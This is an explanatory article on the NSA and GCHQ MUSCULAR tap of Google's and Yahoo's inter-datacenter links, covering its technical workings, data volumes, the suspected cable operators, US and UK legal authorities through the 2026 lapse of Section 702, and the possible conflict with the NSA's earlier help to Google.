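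Google encrypted the connection between a user's computer and its own network with SSL, then the usual name for the web's standard encryption, so that anyone intercepting the traffic along the way couldn't read it. A front-end server received each request from the public internet and had to decrypt it to process it. Google then sent the data through the rest of its systems, including from one data center to another, without encrypting it again.

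A hand-drawn sketch on an NSA slide titled "Google Cloud Exploitation" shows this point. One cloud represents the public internet and the other Google's internal network. *NSA Broke Into Links Between Google, Yahoo Datacenters*, a summary by barlevg on the technology site Slashdot, describes an arrow pointing to the front-end server, with a note that SSL is "added and removed here" and a smiley face. When the Post showed the drawing to two engineers with close ties to Google, they burst out swearing.

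The weakness in the sketch is that Google decrypted its users' traffic and then sent it between its data centers unencrypted. This isn't a flaw in SSL, because any website that encrypts its users' connections has to decrypt them somewhere. Google could have encrypted the data again before it left the building, a method called link encryption, and had already begun to do so when the story appeared.

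The encryption Google did use seems to have worked. An earlier Post article, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post* (2014), reported that on one day in 2012 the NSA collected 444,743 email address books from Yahoo but only 33,697 from Gmail. The reporters suggested that this was because Yahoo still left its connections to users unencrypted by default, while Google had encrypted Gmail's since 2010. If they were right, Gmail had become hard to read on the public internet, which made a tap behind the front-end server more valuable. But MUSCULAR was already running when Google made the change, so this cannot be why the program began.

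### From the cable to Fort Meade

MUSCULAR's equipment was in Britain. NSA's *The Cryptologic Provider of Intelligence from Global High-Capacity Telecommunications Systems*, a set of slides on the agency's cable programs, designates it DS-200B and describes it as a "large international access located in United Kingdom." An access here is a place where an agency can copy traffic. Dice's *How NSA Hacked Yahoo, Google Datacenter Networks* reported that this one worked through a telecommunications company the documents did not name.

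The published slides don't show how the agencies copied the traffic. Nicholas McKeown, a networking expert at Stanford, gave Savage and colleagues three possibilities. Someone could clip a listening device to the cable, insert a splitter that sends a copy of the traffic elsewhere, or log in remotely to a switch or router and redirect the data. An operator's help would make any of these easier. A splitter lets the original traffic continue to its destination, so the company at either end would have little reason to notice.

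Gellman and Soltani reconstructed much of what happened to the copied data:

1. GCHQ put everything that arrived into a buffer, a temporary store that held three to five days of traffic before new data replaced the old.
2. Custom-built NSA tools unpacked the data and decoded the special formats that Google and Yahoo used inside their networks.
3. Filters discarded, or "defeated", types of traffic that the NSA did not want.
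4. Other filters picked out what it did want, using selectors, which are search terms such as email addresses. The British operators let the NSA contribute 100,000 of them.
5. The system sent the results to the NSA's data warehouses at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland.

Decoding the traffic took substantial engineering. To speed up their transfers, the companies split them across several links at once. *What are SIGADs starting with DS for?* (2013), citing the technology journalist Sean Gallagher, explains that the agencies had to take these streams apart and then separate the communications of intelligence interest from routine traffic between machines. Yahoo moved email accounts in its own format, Narchive. Weekly notes by the NSA (2013) record that to read it, the agency had to develop custom demultiplexers, tools that separate combined data streams.

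Much of the traffic between data centers has nothing to do with anyone's correspondence. The Post reported that the NSA tried to filter out all data from Google's web crawler, the software that collects pages for its search engine. NSA's *SSO Collection Optimization* (2013), a set of slides from the division that handles cable access, lists four more filters under Google's name. Their labels refer to AdWords, Google's advertising system; Blogger, its blogging service; Bigtable; and something called "teragoogle". All four labels include "dev", so some of the filters may still have been in development.

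The NSA had a practical reason to throw data away. According to the *SSO Collection Optimization Overview*, an internal NSA wiki page, staff who examined content from cable sites in the fall of 2011 found that a significant portion was repetitive or had little intelligence value. Yahoo's web-based messenger, for example, repeatedly checked the server for new mail and online friends. The replies contained the user's address, so a selector matched them every time. In two weeks of December, the agency had to switch off at least eight selectors because they were returning too much data.

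The Narchive notes, written in February 2013, show that the NSA sometimes understood little about what it was collecting. Yahoo had been transferring entire accounts in this format since July 2012, and the NSA did not know why. Its staff guessed that people were moving, or that Yahoo was backing up foreign data in the United States, and they couldn't predict which account would come next. The transfers' one clear advantage over intercepted webmail was that attachments came with the messages. But nearly three-fifths of the emails in a sample of about 10,000 were more than six months old, and analysts complained that the old mail was "diluting" their work.

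The division proposed to stop sending some of the older messages to long-term storage. It acknowledged in its notes that the archives let analysts see a target's past activity, but added that the NSA could get "the exact same data" on demand through the legal process for surveillance inside the United States. For this part of MUSCULAR, at least, the agency's own staff thought a court-approved route would have worked as well. The proposal would not have ended the copying, because those messages would still have reached the temporary store in Britain, where analysts could search them for new targets.

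### How much data was involved?

The most widely quoted figure for MUSCULAR is the 181,280,466 new records it sent to Fort Meade in the 30 days before January 9, 2013, or about 6 million a day.

Gellman and Soltani wrote that the records ranged from metadata, such as who wrote to whom and when, to content such as text, audio and video, so a record is not the same as an email. *What are SIGADs starting with DS for?* quotes an NSA explanation that the counting tool includes only metadata records that reach headquarters. If that applied to this figure, the count leaves out the content of messages and everything that stayed in Britain. Either way, the figure does not show how many people the program affected, because one busy account could produce many records.

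Six million records a day, divided among the NSA's 100,000 selectors, is 60 per selector. Gellman and Soltani thought 100,000 selectors could not easily account for so many records, which would mean the NSA was also keeping data about people it had not picked out. This is possible, but the average doesn't prove it, because an account whose software checks for new mail every few minutes could generate 60 records in a morning. On the other hand, many selectors must have matched nothing on this cable on a given day, so the active ones would have needed far more than 60 each. The answer depends on what the NSA counted as a record and whether it required a selector before keeping metadata, and neither is clear from the published documents.

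The equipment's capacity limited how much data the NSA could take in. The agency's slides list four processing units of 2.5 gigabits each, for a total of 10, and a later expansion to 20. The slides leave out "per second", but such equipment is normally rated that way. At those rates, the original system could take in at most 108 terabytes a day, and the expanded one 216. To hold three to five days of data at the expanded system's maximum rate, the buffer would have needed about 650 to 1,080 terabytes. Actual traffic was presumably lower, since network links rarely run full all day.

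Very little of this went into permanent storage as content. In early 2013, MUSCULAR had a daily allocation of 60 gigabytes in PINWALE, the NSA's database for the content of communications, and Yahoo's Narchive transfers were using a quarter of it. Sixty gigabytes is about one part in 3,600 of the most the expanded system could take in a day. Even if the links were running at only a tenth of capacity, the NSA would have kept less than 0.3 percent as content. The agency could therefore truthfully say that it kept only a small fraction, though its critics would also be right that it and GCHQ had copied everybody's data to find that fraction.

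How much of Google's internal traffic passed through the site is unknown. Undersea cables of the period commonly carried 10 gigabits a second on each wavelength of light, and a single fiber could carry dozens of wavelengths. The NSA's equipment could process the equivalent of one full wavelength at first and two later. Gellman and Soltani wrote that the agencies were copying "entire data flows", which is consistent with that capacity if it means everything on the channels they had tapped. The agencies did not necessarily see everything Google moved between its data centers, because most of that traffic had no obvious reason to go through Britain.

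MUSCULAR was also small compared with INCENSER, another cable program that the NSA and GCHQ ran in Britain. Over the same 30 days, INCENSER produced more than 14 billion metadata records, 77 times MUSCULAR's total. Its data came from Nigella, an access point in Cornwall. The Intercept (2014) reported that Nigella gave GCHQ the communications of millions of people from a cable that runs from England across Asia. That cable carried the traffic of many companies and their customers, whereas MUSCULAR concentrated on the internal networks of two companies.

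The amount of data a program collected is a poor guide to its intelligence value, though. The NSA's cable slides rank the sources behind the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, in the first months of 2010. INCENSER came eleventh, and DS-200, the wider body of British cable collection that includes MUSCULAR, came fifteenth. The chart does not give MUSCULAR's own share, and the program was less than a year old at the time. The Post also reported that briefing documents credited MUSCULAR with important leads against hostile foreign governments. The people who ran the program wrote those documents and had an interest in making it look useful, but nothing published contradicts that claim.

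### How reporters knew that the links were private

The sketch with the smiley face became the best-known piece of evidence. It shows that somebody at the NSA understood where Google's encryption ended. It does not prove on its own that anyone tapped the traffic, because an analyst could have drawn it while planning an operation that never took place.

The better evidence was the format of the data. Gellman told PBS NewsHour that, besides the agencies' description of what they were doing, the documents showed traffic in formats that Google and Yahoo used only to move data inside their own networks. This traffic never crossed the public internet, so anyone who had it must have had access to those networks. The filters are also evidence of access, since the NSA is unlikely to have written rules for discarding Bigtable traffic unless it was receiving some.

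One slide, headed "Serendipity - New Protocols", shows a sample of the captured traffic, which an NSA analyst has labeled "internal server-to-server authentication". Most of it is unreadable machine code, but it includes what looks like a request from one Google server to another to change a database. It also repeatedly mentions "gaia", the name of the sign-in system whose code the Aurora intruders had reportedly stolen. The sample also includes a description of a user's web browser, which Google's front-end server would have received from the user and passed along.

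The label also includes the phrase "based on hard selector", meaning that a specific search term, probably a target's email address, triggered the capture. Selectors therefore worked on internal traffic between Google's servers as well as on email. A person's address could appear in a message between two servers checking whether to let that person log in, and the system would save that message too. The heading suggests that the NSA found this type of traffic by luck.

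In a post quoted in The Desk's *Google security techs on NSA hackers*, Mike Hearn, a Google security engineer in Zurich, identified the sample as "internal database replication traffic for the anti-hacking system I worked on" for more than two years. Replication keeps copies of a database in different places the same. Hearn was plainly angry and was speaking for himself, not for Google, but his statement is the nearest thing to a public confirmation from inside the company that the data was genuine.

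PBS NewsHour reported that on the day the Post's story appeared, General Alexander said he did not know what the report was, and that the NSA was "not authorized" to do such a thing and had to "go through a court process". Gellman replied the next day that Alexander had denied tapping the companies' servers and databases, but the Post had written about the traffic between them. Savage and colleagues noted that a later NSA statement did not directly address the claim about data links, though it said it was "not true" that the agency collected vast quantities of Americans' data this way.

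An intelligence agency might also have obtained a few samples of internal traffic by breaking into a Google computer. The slides make that unlikely, because they list MUSCULAR among the NSA's cable programs and measure its capacity in gigabits. The documents leave little doubt that the agencies tapped the links, but they contain much less information about where. Gellman acknowledged on television, "We don't know where it is."

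### Which operator gave access?

Suspicion fell mainly on Level 3, a company based near Denver and then the world's largest operator of long-distance internet cables. A person briefed on Google's infrastructure told Savage and colleagues that Level 3 provided cables for Google. The company replied that it complied with the law wherever it operated, and that governments seeking help with investigations generally prohibit disclosure of that help. Techdirt's *Was Level 3 The Weak Link That Gave The Feds A Way* took this as a strong hint that the government had gained access through Level 3 and forbidden it to say so. The statement is consistent with that, but a company with nothing to hide in this case might have said the same thing to avoid discussing other cases.

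There was also some documentary evidence that Level 3 worked with GCHQ. *NSA Eavesdropping on Google and Yahoo Networks* (Schneier, 2013) quoted an earlier news report on a leaked document that named seven telecommunications companies as GCHQ's partners and gave their code names: Level 3 ("Little"), BT, Verizon Business, Vodafone Cable, Global Crossing, Viatel and Interoute. Schneier wrote that Level 3 already cooperated with the NSA, but the passage he quoted concerns GCHQ. It makes Level 3 a plausible candidate for an access point in Britain, along with the other six companies.

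In late November 2013, Perlroth and Markoff reported in the New York Times article *NSA may have tapped data on cables* that people familiar with Google's and Yahoo's infrastructure believed government spies had targeted the fiber-optic cables, which belonged to companies such as Verizon, BT, Vodafone and Level 3. Three unnamed people with knowledge of Google's and Yahoo's systems said that data on Level 3's cables between the data centers was unencrypted. That made the cables a good place to tap, but none of the three is reported to have known that anyone had tapped them, and the reporters wrote that it was "impossible to say for certain" how the NSA had got the data.

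Level 3 did not directly answer when the Times asked whether it had given the NSA or its foreign partners access. It said that it provided customer data to governments only when the law of the country where the data was located compelled it to, which was a narrower statement than its first. That would be consistent with a compulsory order in Britain. The reporters also found a financial filing in which Level 3 described an agreement with the US Departments of Homeland Security, Justice and Defense that set requirements for how it managed its traffic, stored information and screened its staff. The agreement shows that the company had close dealings with the American government, but the filing does not mention Google or any tap.

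Savage and colleagues reported that, according to GCHQ documents from the same leak, the agency had gained "new access opportunities" into Google's systems by 2012, and that nobody outside the agency knew what the phrase meant. MUSCULAR was several years old by then, so the phrase could refer to an expansion of it or to something else.

Proof that Google's data traveled on Level 3's fiber would not show that Level 3 gave the agencies access. At Nigella, the Indian company Reliance Communications owned the cable, but GCHQ's partner was a British rival, Cable & Wireless, which appears to have helped GCHQ obtain the data from Reliance's cable. The Intercept reported that Cable & Wireless was receiving more than £5 million under an annual lease for access to cables. MUSCULAR could have worked the same way, with one company carrying Google's traffic and another giving the agencies access where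 the two companies' networks met.

Schneier concluded that Google could no longer trust its bandwidth providers not to betray it. Google did not know which provider was involved or whether that provider had any choice, so it could not solve the problem by changing suppliers.

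## What legal authority did the agencies use?

In 2013 the NSA had two legal routes to a Gmail account. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let it order Google to hand over a foreigner's messages, which it did through PRISM. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs most of the NSA's collection abroad, where the agency usually didn't need a court's approval or have to tell the company. The tap on Google's links relied on this order. Because the equipment was in Britain, GCHQ also needed authority under British law.

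### Orders that the company sees

Congress passed FISA in 1978, after revelations that intelligence agencies had spied on civil rights activists and antiwar protesters. As Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*, told a Senate committee, the law required the government to get an order from a special court for each target of surveillance inside the United States. It had to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. (Goitein works at the Brennan Center for Justice, which wants tighter limits on surveillance.) By the 2000s American companies were carrying much of the world's email, so the government needed such an order even to read foreigners' messages if it collected them from a US provider. Section 702, which Congress enacted in 2008, removed that requirement for foreigners abroad. It works like this:

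1. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information on terrorism, and submit their procedures to the FISA court.
2. The court approves the certification and the procedures or orders changes. It does not approve individual targets.
3. The agencies choose targets who are not Americans and whom they reasonably believe to be abroad.
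4. Under PRISM, the government sends a company such as Google a target's selector, and the company must turn over the communications to and from it.

A company that objects can challenge the order, called a directive, before the FISA court. The government can ask the same court to enforce it, and a company that still refuses risks being held in contempt. One provider succeeded in 2023 by persuading the court that the law did not cover its type of business, but Congress changed the law the next year.

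However, a company may not know when collection under Section 702 affects its users. In a second form of collection, called upstream, the NSA scans traffic on the internet's main cables as it enters and leaves the United States. The company that operates the cable helps, but an email provider whose traffic passes through it need not receive an order.

### Collection that needs no order

Whether FISA applies depends largely on where the government collects the information. Goitein told the senators that the law covers most surveillance inside the United States but leaves out most surveillance abroad, unless the government is deliberately targeting an American. For surveillance outside FISA, presidents claim their own constitutional authority, and Executive Order 12333 sets the rules. The attorney general approves procedures for handling Americans' information, but no court reviews them.

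Gellman and Soltani reported that the NSA could presume that anyone using a foreign data link was a foreigner. They also reported that Senator Dianne Feinstein, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had acknowledged that Congress did little to oversee collection under the order.

For example, suppose a woman in Ohio emails her brother in Texas, and both are American citizens. Google stores the message in Iowa and sends a copy to a data center in Finland, over a cable that passes through Britain.

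Under Section 702, the NSA could not target either of them. Google would hand over only messages to or from a foreign target, so this email would stay with Google. If the woman had written to a target in Pakistan, the NSA would receive that message. Officials call this incidental collection. To get the rest of her mail from Google, the government would need an individual court order or a warrant, which Google would see.

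Under Executive Order 12333, sending the copy to Finland would be enough to expose it to collection. If it traveled on a tapped channel, GCHQ's equipment would store it for a few days with everything else. Its presence on a foreign link would wrongly suggest that it belonged to a foreigner. If it matched a selector, the system would send it to Fort Meade. An analyst who then realized that both writers were American would have to follow the attorney general's rules on keeping and sharing it. Google would not know about any of these steps.

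The NSA would still have needed a court order to use the cable to target the woman. FISA protects a known American inside the United States from such targeting wherever the interception happens. The 2008 law extended court approval to the targeting of Americans abroad, which FISA had previously left unregulated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the FISA Amendments Act*. But both protections depend on whom the agency is targeting, so a system that copies everything on a channel without targeting anyone can take in an American's email without triggering either.

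The two routes differ less for Google's users outside the United States, because no judge approves the targeting of an individual foreigner under either one. The remaining difference is that under the executive order, no company receives a demand that it can object to, and no court reviews the general procedures.

### Judge Bates's ruling

In October 2011 Judge John Bates of the FISA court ruled on a smaller version of the same problem. He had learned that the NSA's upstream collection inside the United States gathered "transactions", each of which could contain many emails, for instance when a person's inbox loaded on a screen. If one email matched a selector, the NSA got them all. This way, the NSA acquired tens of thousands of emails a year between people inside the United States.

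Bates held that the NSA's rules for handling these bundles violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Gellman and Soltani summarized this as a finding that the program was illegal, which is a little too broad, because Bates allowed the collection to continue once the NSA tightened its rules that fall.

MUSCULAR had a similar problem on a larger scale. When Yahoo moved an account between data centers, the tap could pick up years of a user's email at once. But the NSA had to explain its upstream collection to Bates only because it took place in the United States under Section 702. The FISA court had no jurisdiction over a cable tap in Britain that targeted no particular American, so the NSA had no procedures to submit for his approval.

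The Fourth Amendment might still protect an American's email on a foreign cable, but someone would have to sue to enforce it. Goitein testified that lawsuits over FISA violations have consistently failed, even though Congress expressly authorized them, either because courts took a narrow view of who could sue or because the government invoked state secrets. A suit over a cable tap abroad would probably meet the same obstacles.

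### The NSA's defense

General Alexander first responded to the Post's story by saying that the NSA had to go through a court, which was true of PRISM but not of most collection abroad. Later that day, the agency said in a statement that it had several legal authorities and denied using Executive Order 12333 to get around the limits in FISA and Section 702. It also denied collecting vast quantities of Americans' data in this way, and said that it followed procedures approved by the attorney general and sought only valid foreign intelligence targets.

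The first denial concerns the NSA's motive, which does not appear in any of the published documents. A tap in Britain would have been useful even if the NSA was not trying to avoid American law, since GCHQ already had access to cables there and most of Google's users were foreigners. The NSA could also have got Yahoo's archived mail through the legal process in the United States, so it did not always need a way around FISA for known foreign targets.

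The documents do show that the tap let the NSA collect data in ways it could not have inside the United States. Gellman and Soltani found references to "full take" and "bulk access" operations on the two companies' networks, and wrote that collecting internet content on that scale would be illegal in the United States. The NSA used 100,000 selectors on MUSCULAR, more than twice as many as in PRISM. John Schindler, a former NSA analyst who often defended the agency, told them that its lawyers' job was to stay within the law while "exploiting every loophole". He was speaking generally and did not claim to know why the NSA had joined this program. The denial may therefore be accurate about the agency's intentions, but FISA's limits did not apply to the tap, whatever the NSA's reasons for using it.

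The second denial depends partly on the word "collect". A Defense Department regulation in force at the time treated electronic data as collected only once an agency had processed it into intelligible form. Email that sat in GCHQ's buffer and then expired might not have counted as collected. The published figures give no breakdown by nationality, so nobody outside the agencies can say how much of what reached Fort Meade belonged to Americans.

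In his 2014 essay *The Continuing Public/Private Surveillance Partnership*, Schneier warned that when an official denies doing something "under this program" or "under this authority", the agency is almost certainly doing it under another. His example was a statement by the NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, that technology companies had known about collection under Section 702. De was right about PRISM, since the companies received the orders, but this did not mean that they knew about MUSCULAR. Schneier's claim is too strong as a general rule, but it fits Alexander's answer well.

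### The British warrants

GCHQ's part came under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. An ordinary interception warrant named a person or a set of premises. A second type, under section 8(4), named neither and could cover everything on a cable if the aim was to intercept "external" communications, meaning those sent or received outside the British Islands. Google's traffic between Iowa and Finland would qualify. Neither government has published a warrant for MUSCULAR, but a section 8(4) warrant fits what the program did.

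A government minister, usually the foreign secretary in GCHQ's case, signed the warrant, and no judge had to approve it. The minister also signed a certificate describing the material analysts could examine. Analysts generally could not search the intercepted content for a person known to be in Britain, but people elsewhere, including Americans, did not have that protection. The law required telecommunications companies to help and made it a crime for them to reveal the warrant, so an operator in Google's supply chain might not have told Google.

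Vodafone, which bought GCHQ's partner Cable & Wireless in 2012, has said that it was only complying with lawful warrants. *GCHQ and UK Mass Surveillance*, by the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, argues that Cable & Wireless went further by helping GCHQ take data from some companies that had received no warrant. It also argues that GCHQ's first filtering of the traffic fell into a gap in the rules, because the warrant came before that step and the safeguards for analysts applied only after it.

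In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* that this system had violated the right to privacy. The court accepted that a country may intercept communications in bulk. It objected that nobody independent of the government had approved the warrants, that the warrant applications did not describe the types of selectors, and that analysts could use selectors tied to a specific person without prior approval inside the agency.

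By then Parliament had replaced the system with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which still allows bulk interception warrants for communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive. Under the new act, a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner, must approve the minister's decision before a warrant takes effect. Parliament amended the act in 2024 but kept bulk interception, so GCHQ could seek a warrant today for a tap like MUSCULAR. A judge would see the application, but Google probably would not, because the agency would serve the warrant on the company that runs the cable.

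### What the American reforms changed

In January 2014, President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 28, the first reform that applied directly to programs like MUSCULAR. It limited the use of data collected in bulk to six purposes, including counterterrorism and cybersecurity, and gave foreigners some of the privacy protections that Americans had. The directive restricted what the agencies could do with the data but did not restrict copying it. It also exempted data that an agency held only temporarily to find its targets' messages, which fairly describes much of the data in MUSCULAR's buffer.

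Congress did less to limit collection abroad. In December 2014 it set a general five-year limit, with many exceptions, on how long agencies could keep Americans' communications they had collected without a court order. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and created a panel of outside lawyers to argue before the FISA court, but neither change affected taps on foreign cables.

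In October 2022 President Biden replaced most of Obama's directive with an order requiring that signals intelligence be necessary and proportionate. He wanted to restore the transfer of personal data from Europe to American companies, which European courts had blocked twice because of US surveillance. A lower European Union court upheld the resulting arrangement in September 2025, and Goitein noted that an appeal was pending. Both reforms were presidential orders, so a later president can revoke them without Congress's approval.

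Goitein told the Senate in January 2026 that there were still "exceedingly few" statutory protections for Americans' privacy under Executive Order 12333 and no judicial oversight. The legal gap that exposed the Ohio woman's email in 2013 therefore remained. Goitein asked Congress to protect Americans' communications wherever the government obtains them.

### Which companies the government can compel

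When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it widened the range of businesses that the government could order to help, in response to the provider's victory in 2023. The amendment's drafters used vague language to avoid revealing the type of provider, which is classified, but press reports identified it as a data center for cloud computing.

The old definition covered companies that provide communications services, such as Verizon or Google. The new one covers almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for hotels, homes, restaurants and some community facilities. Goitein argued that the new definition could cover barber shops and office landlords, and that a business that couldn't separate out one target's messages might have to give the NSA access to the equipment itself. The Biden administration promised to use the amendment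 only for the type of provider in the court case, but the promise does not bind later administrations.

The data center is a more important example than the barber shop, which is an unlikely target. Many companies keep their computers in buildings that someone else runs. If the government sends its directive to the building's operator, the company whose data is on the machines may never learn of it. The statute would still let the government collect only foreign targets' communications, and a court would still review the procedures. But the company would be in much the same position as Google was with its leased cables, because someone else would control access to its data and might have to keep an order secret.

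### Section 702 after June 2026

The 2024 law was due to expire on April 20, 2026. Congress postponed the deadline by ten days and then by another 45 (The Washington Times, 2026). In June the House rejected a further extension in a 218–198 vote. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes the collapse of Democratic support to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies.

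Section 702 expired on June 12, along with the rest of its part of FISA. Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals and directives remain in force until they expire. Lawmakers have said the FISA court approved a year of collection in March, and Sledge says it ends on March 17, 2027. PRISM therefore continues for now. Companies must still obey existing directives, but they can challenge them and are protected from lawsuits for complying. A White House official warned in June that companies could refuse new requests. When Section 702 nearly expired in 2024, some had begun to resist existing requests.

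The expired sections also include the 2008 requirement for court approval to target Americans abroad. The executive order still requires the attorney general to find probable cause in such cases, but that check is internal to the executive branch. News coverage of the lapse has mostly ignored this change.

In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. Some members of both parties wanted to do this through the annual defense bill, while privacy groups demanded that searches of Americans' messages require a warrant. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an anoni.net community article dated December 4, reported that as of November 18 negotiators had not settled whether the bill would restore Section 702. Unless Congress renews it, the government will generally need an individual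 court order for each target once the current approval runs out.

None of this affects collection abroad. Eddington (2026) pointed out before the expiry, in *The FISA Section 702 Lapse "Going Dark" Myth*, that collection under Executive Order 12333 would continue unchanged. In June, senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley urged the administration to look for other lawful ways to collect the same intelligence and to draft a new executive order if necessary. Tech Policy Press' *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms* objected that using such an order to force American companies to hand over messages without a warrant would be unconstitutional.

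If that is right, an executive order could not replace PRISM, but it could direct the agencies to collect more abroad, where they don't need the American company's help. A lasting lapse of Section 702 would then end the collection that companies can see and contest, and give the NSA more reason to collect abroad without their knowledge.

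## Was the NSA's help connected to the tapping?

No public document shows that information from Google helped the NSA and GCHQ tap Google's links. The access point in Britain was running before Google asked for help, so the cooperation cannot have given the agencies their access to the cable. It might still have helped them interpret the data they collected there. The NSA staff who advised Google may also have known about the tap and not told the company.

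### What happened when

The dates for the tap come from NSA slides on the agency's cable programs. One slide lists MUSCULAR as "Operational July 2009", five months before Google detected the intrusion. New equipment doubled the site's intake in May 2010, three months after the Washington Post reported that Google and the NSA were working out an agreement.

| Date | Google and the NSA | The tap |
|---|---|---|
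| July 2009 | | The British access point begins operating |
| December 2009 | Google detects the Aurora intrusion | |
| January–February 2010 | Google asks the NSA for help, and the press reports it | |
| May 2010 | | New equipment raises the intake from 10 to 20 gigabits |
| December 2011 | Alexander thanks Brin for his team's work in the Enduring Security Framework | |
| June 2012 | Alexander invites Schmidt to a classified briefing in August | |
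| December 2012–January 2013 | | The program sends 181 million records to Fort Meade in 30 days |
| October 2013 | Google learns of the tap from the press | |

The slides give no date for the first collection from Google's links, and the published pages do not mention Google. Dice's *NSA Targeting Google, Yahoo Servers* repeats the earliest dated figure for how much the program collected from Google and Yahoo, which covers the 30 days ending January 9, 2013. The agencies could have started collecting from Google's links at any point in the three and a half years before that.

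If the agencies copied Google's traffic from the start of the tapping, Google took its problem to an agency that was already reading its internal data. In that case, the NSA may have behaved the same way throughout, and Google only found out in 2013. If the agencies added Google's links later, say in 2011, the NSA began taking the company's private traffic after agreeing to help protect it, which looks worse. The first version is simpler, because a site that copies everything on a channel would pick up Google's data as soon as Google used that channel. But nobody outside the agencies knows when Google's data first crossed the tapped cable, or when the agencies chose to process it.

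The May 2010 expansion is weak evidence of a connection. The agencies had to order the equipment and install it at a secret site, so they had probably planned the expansion before Google asked for help. The extra capacity also served all the traffic at the site, not just Google's.

### Did the two missions run separately?

In 2010 the NSA had separate directorates for spying (Signals Intelligence) and protective work (Information Assurance). Lyngaas (2016), in the trade magazine FCW, wrote that the defenders' job included discovering software flaws and that part of the spies' job was exploiting them. Admiral Michael Rogers, who succeeded Alexander as director in 2014, complained of "walls of granite" between the two directorates and wanted them to work more closely, according to Fortune (2016).

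Such walls would explain how the NSA could help Google in good faith while tapping it. Intelligence agencies normally restrict knowledge of secret programs to those who need it, and a specialist comparing malware samples didn't need to know about a cable site in Britain. The NSA also shared the site with GCHQ. The slides describe the two agencies working out together what to collect there, and list a plan for the "partner" to take full control of the systems.

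The two directorates cannot have been completely separate, though. Much of the intelligence on hackers that the NSA reportedly offered Google would have come from spying, so the collectors must have passed some information to the defenders, although the defenders need not have passed any back. Both directorates also answered to Alexander, who dealt with Google's executives himself. Nothing published shows whether he knew, when he wrote to Brin and Schmidt, that his agency was reading Google's links.

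Rogers was describing the agency in general, several years later, so his remark does not show what happened to Google's files in 2010. To find that out, an investigator would need to know which office handled Google's request, who received the material Google sent, and what rules limited its use.

### Did Google's information help the collectors?

Information about Google's network would have been useful to the people running MUSCULAR. They had to work out the private formats in which Google's data centers exchanged data, and one news report from February 2010 said Google might share network configurations, among other things. The slides also list "IP subnet promotion" as a MUSCULAR capability, which apparently means that it could pick out traffic by blocks of internet addresses. A list of the addresses Google used internally would have made that easier.

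Nate Cardozo, a lawyer at the digital rights group EFF, suspected that while the NSA was securing American products, it was also "looking for weaknesses in the exact same products", according to comments quoted by The Daily Dot. The Daily Dot called his suspicion warranted because the NSA was tapping the companies' fiber at the same time. The timing shows that the agency was both helping the companies and tapping their fiber, but not that either effort assisted the other.

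The available evidence suggests that the tap didn't need Google's help. The agencies also read Yahoo's traffic, and built special tools to do it, although the accounts of the 2010 agreement concern only Google. The slide that shows traffic between Google's servers is headed "Serendipity", which would be an odd heading if a colleague had explained the traffic to the analyst. The slide also mentions Gaia, the sign-in system involved in the Aurora theft. Google may well have discussed that theft with the NSA, but the analyst could have learned the name from the captured traffic, where it appeared.

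These points count against a large contribution from Google, but they don't rule out a small one. The best test would be to compare what Google handed over with the NSA's notes on building its decoders and filters. If an address list or format description appeared in the tools soon after Google supplied it, that would be strong evidence of a connection. The NSA's notes on reading Yahoo's archive format have leaked, but no similar record of its work on Google's formats is public.

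### Did the defenders know and say nothing?

This possibility is harder to dismiss. According to press reports from 2010, the NSA was to help Google evaluate its defenses. Anyone reviewing the company's whole network would have asked whether it encrypted the traffic between its data centers. The sketch with the smiley face came from the NSA's collection side, so it isn't evidence that the NSA's defenders knew whether that traffic was encrypted.

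Even if the NSA's advisers kept silent about the tapping, Google already knew that its own links were unencrypted and suspected that governments could tap them. In a statement that Guru3D's *NSA has access to internal Google and Yahoo networks* reprinted, Drummond said the company had "long been concerned about the possibility of this kind of snooping". Google had, however, no sign that anyone was actually doing it. The program was top secret, so an NSA employee who told Google about it would have been committing a crime. But an adviser could have recommended encrypting the links as ordinary good practice, without mentioning the tap. Nobody has reported whether anyone did. The agencies could still read the traffic in January 2013, so any such advice had not yet led Google to protect all of it.

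The assessment also may never have taken place, or it may have covered the intruders' path from an employee's computer to the source code but not the data centers.

The assessment itself would settle much of this, as would the NSA's instructions to defenders who discover a weakness that the agency's own collectors are using. *NSAFullyOffensive* (Peck, 2016), a Freedom of Information Act request made in June 2016, asked for the guidelines and agreements on how the agency decides what to do about flaws that its defensive side has found and its spies are exploiting. The request's public page gives no estimated completion date.

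### Why the conflict exists even if nobody abused it

The most likely of these explanations is that the two directorates worked separately, and the least supported is that Google's information helped the tap. But even if the directorates shared nothing, the NSA as a whole had reasons both to want Google's links protected and to want them left as they were.

The clearest official account of this problem comes from the President's Review Group, which Obama set up in August 2013 after Snowden's disclosures. The panel explained that during the Cold War, the NSA mostly spied on equipment that ordinary Americans did not use. The military could secretly order a fix for a weakness in its own systems and go on exploiting weaknesses in the enemy's. By 2013, soldiers, terrorists, companies and private citizens were all using the same phones, software and networks. A fix for a product with millions of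 owners has to be announced, and once people install it, the NSA and other attackers lose their way in. The panel worried that intelligence collectors who were using such a weakness might be "reluctant to have a patch that blocks their own access."

Google's links fit this description, although the weakness was a lack of encryption rather than a software bug. Encrypting them would have shut out Chinese spies, criminals and anyone else who got access to the cable, but it would also have shut out the NSA. In September 2013, newspapers also reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately weakened an encryption standard that others relied on.

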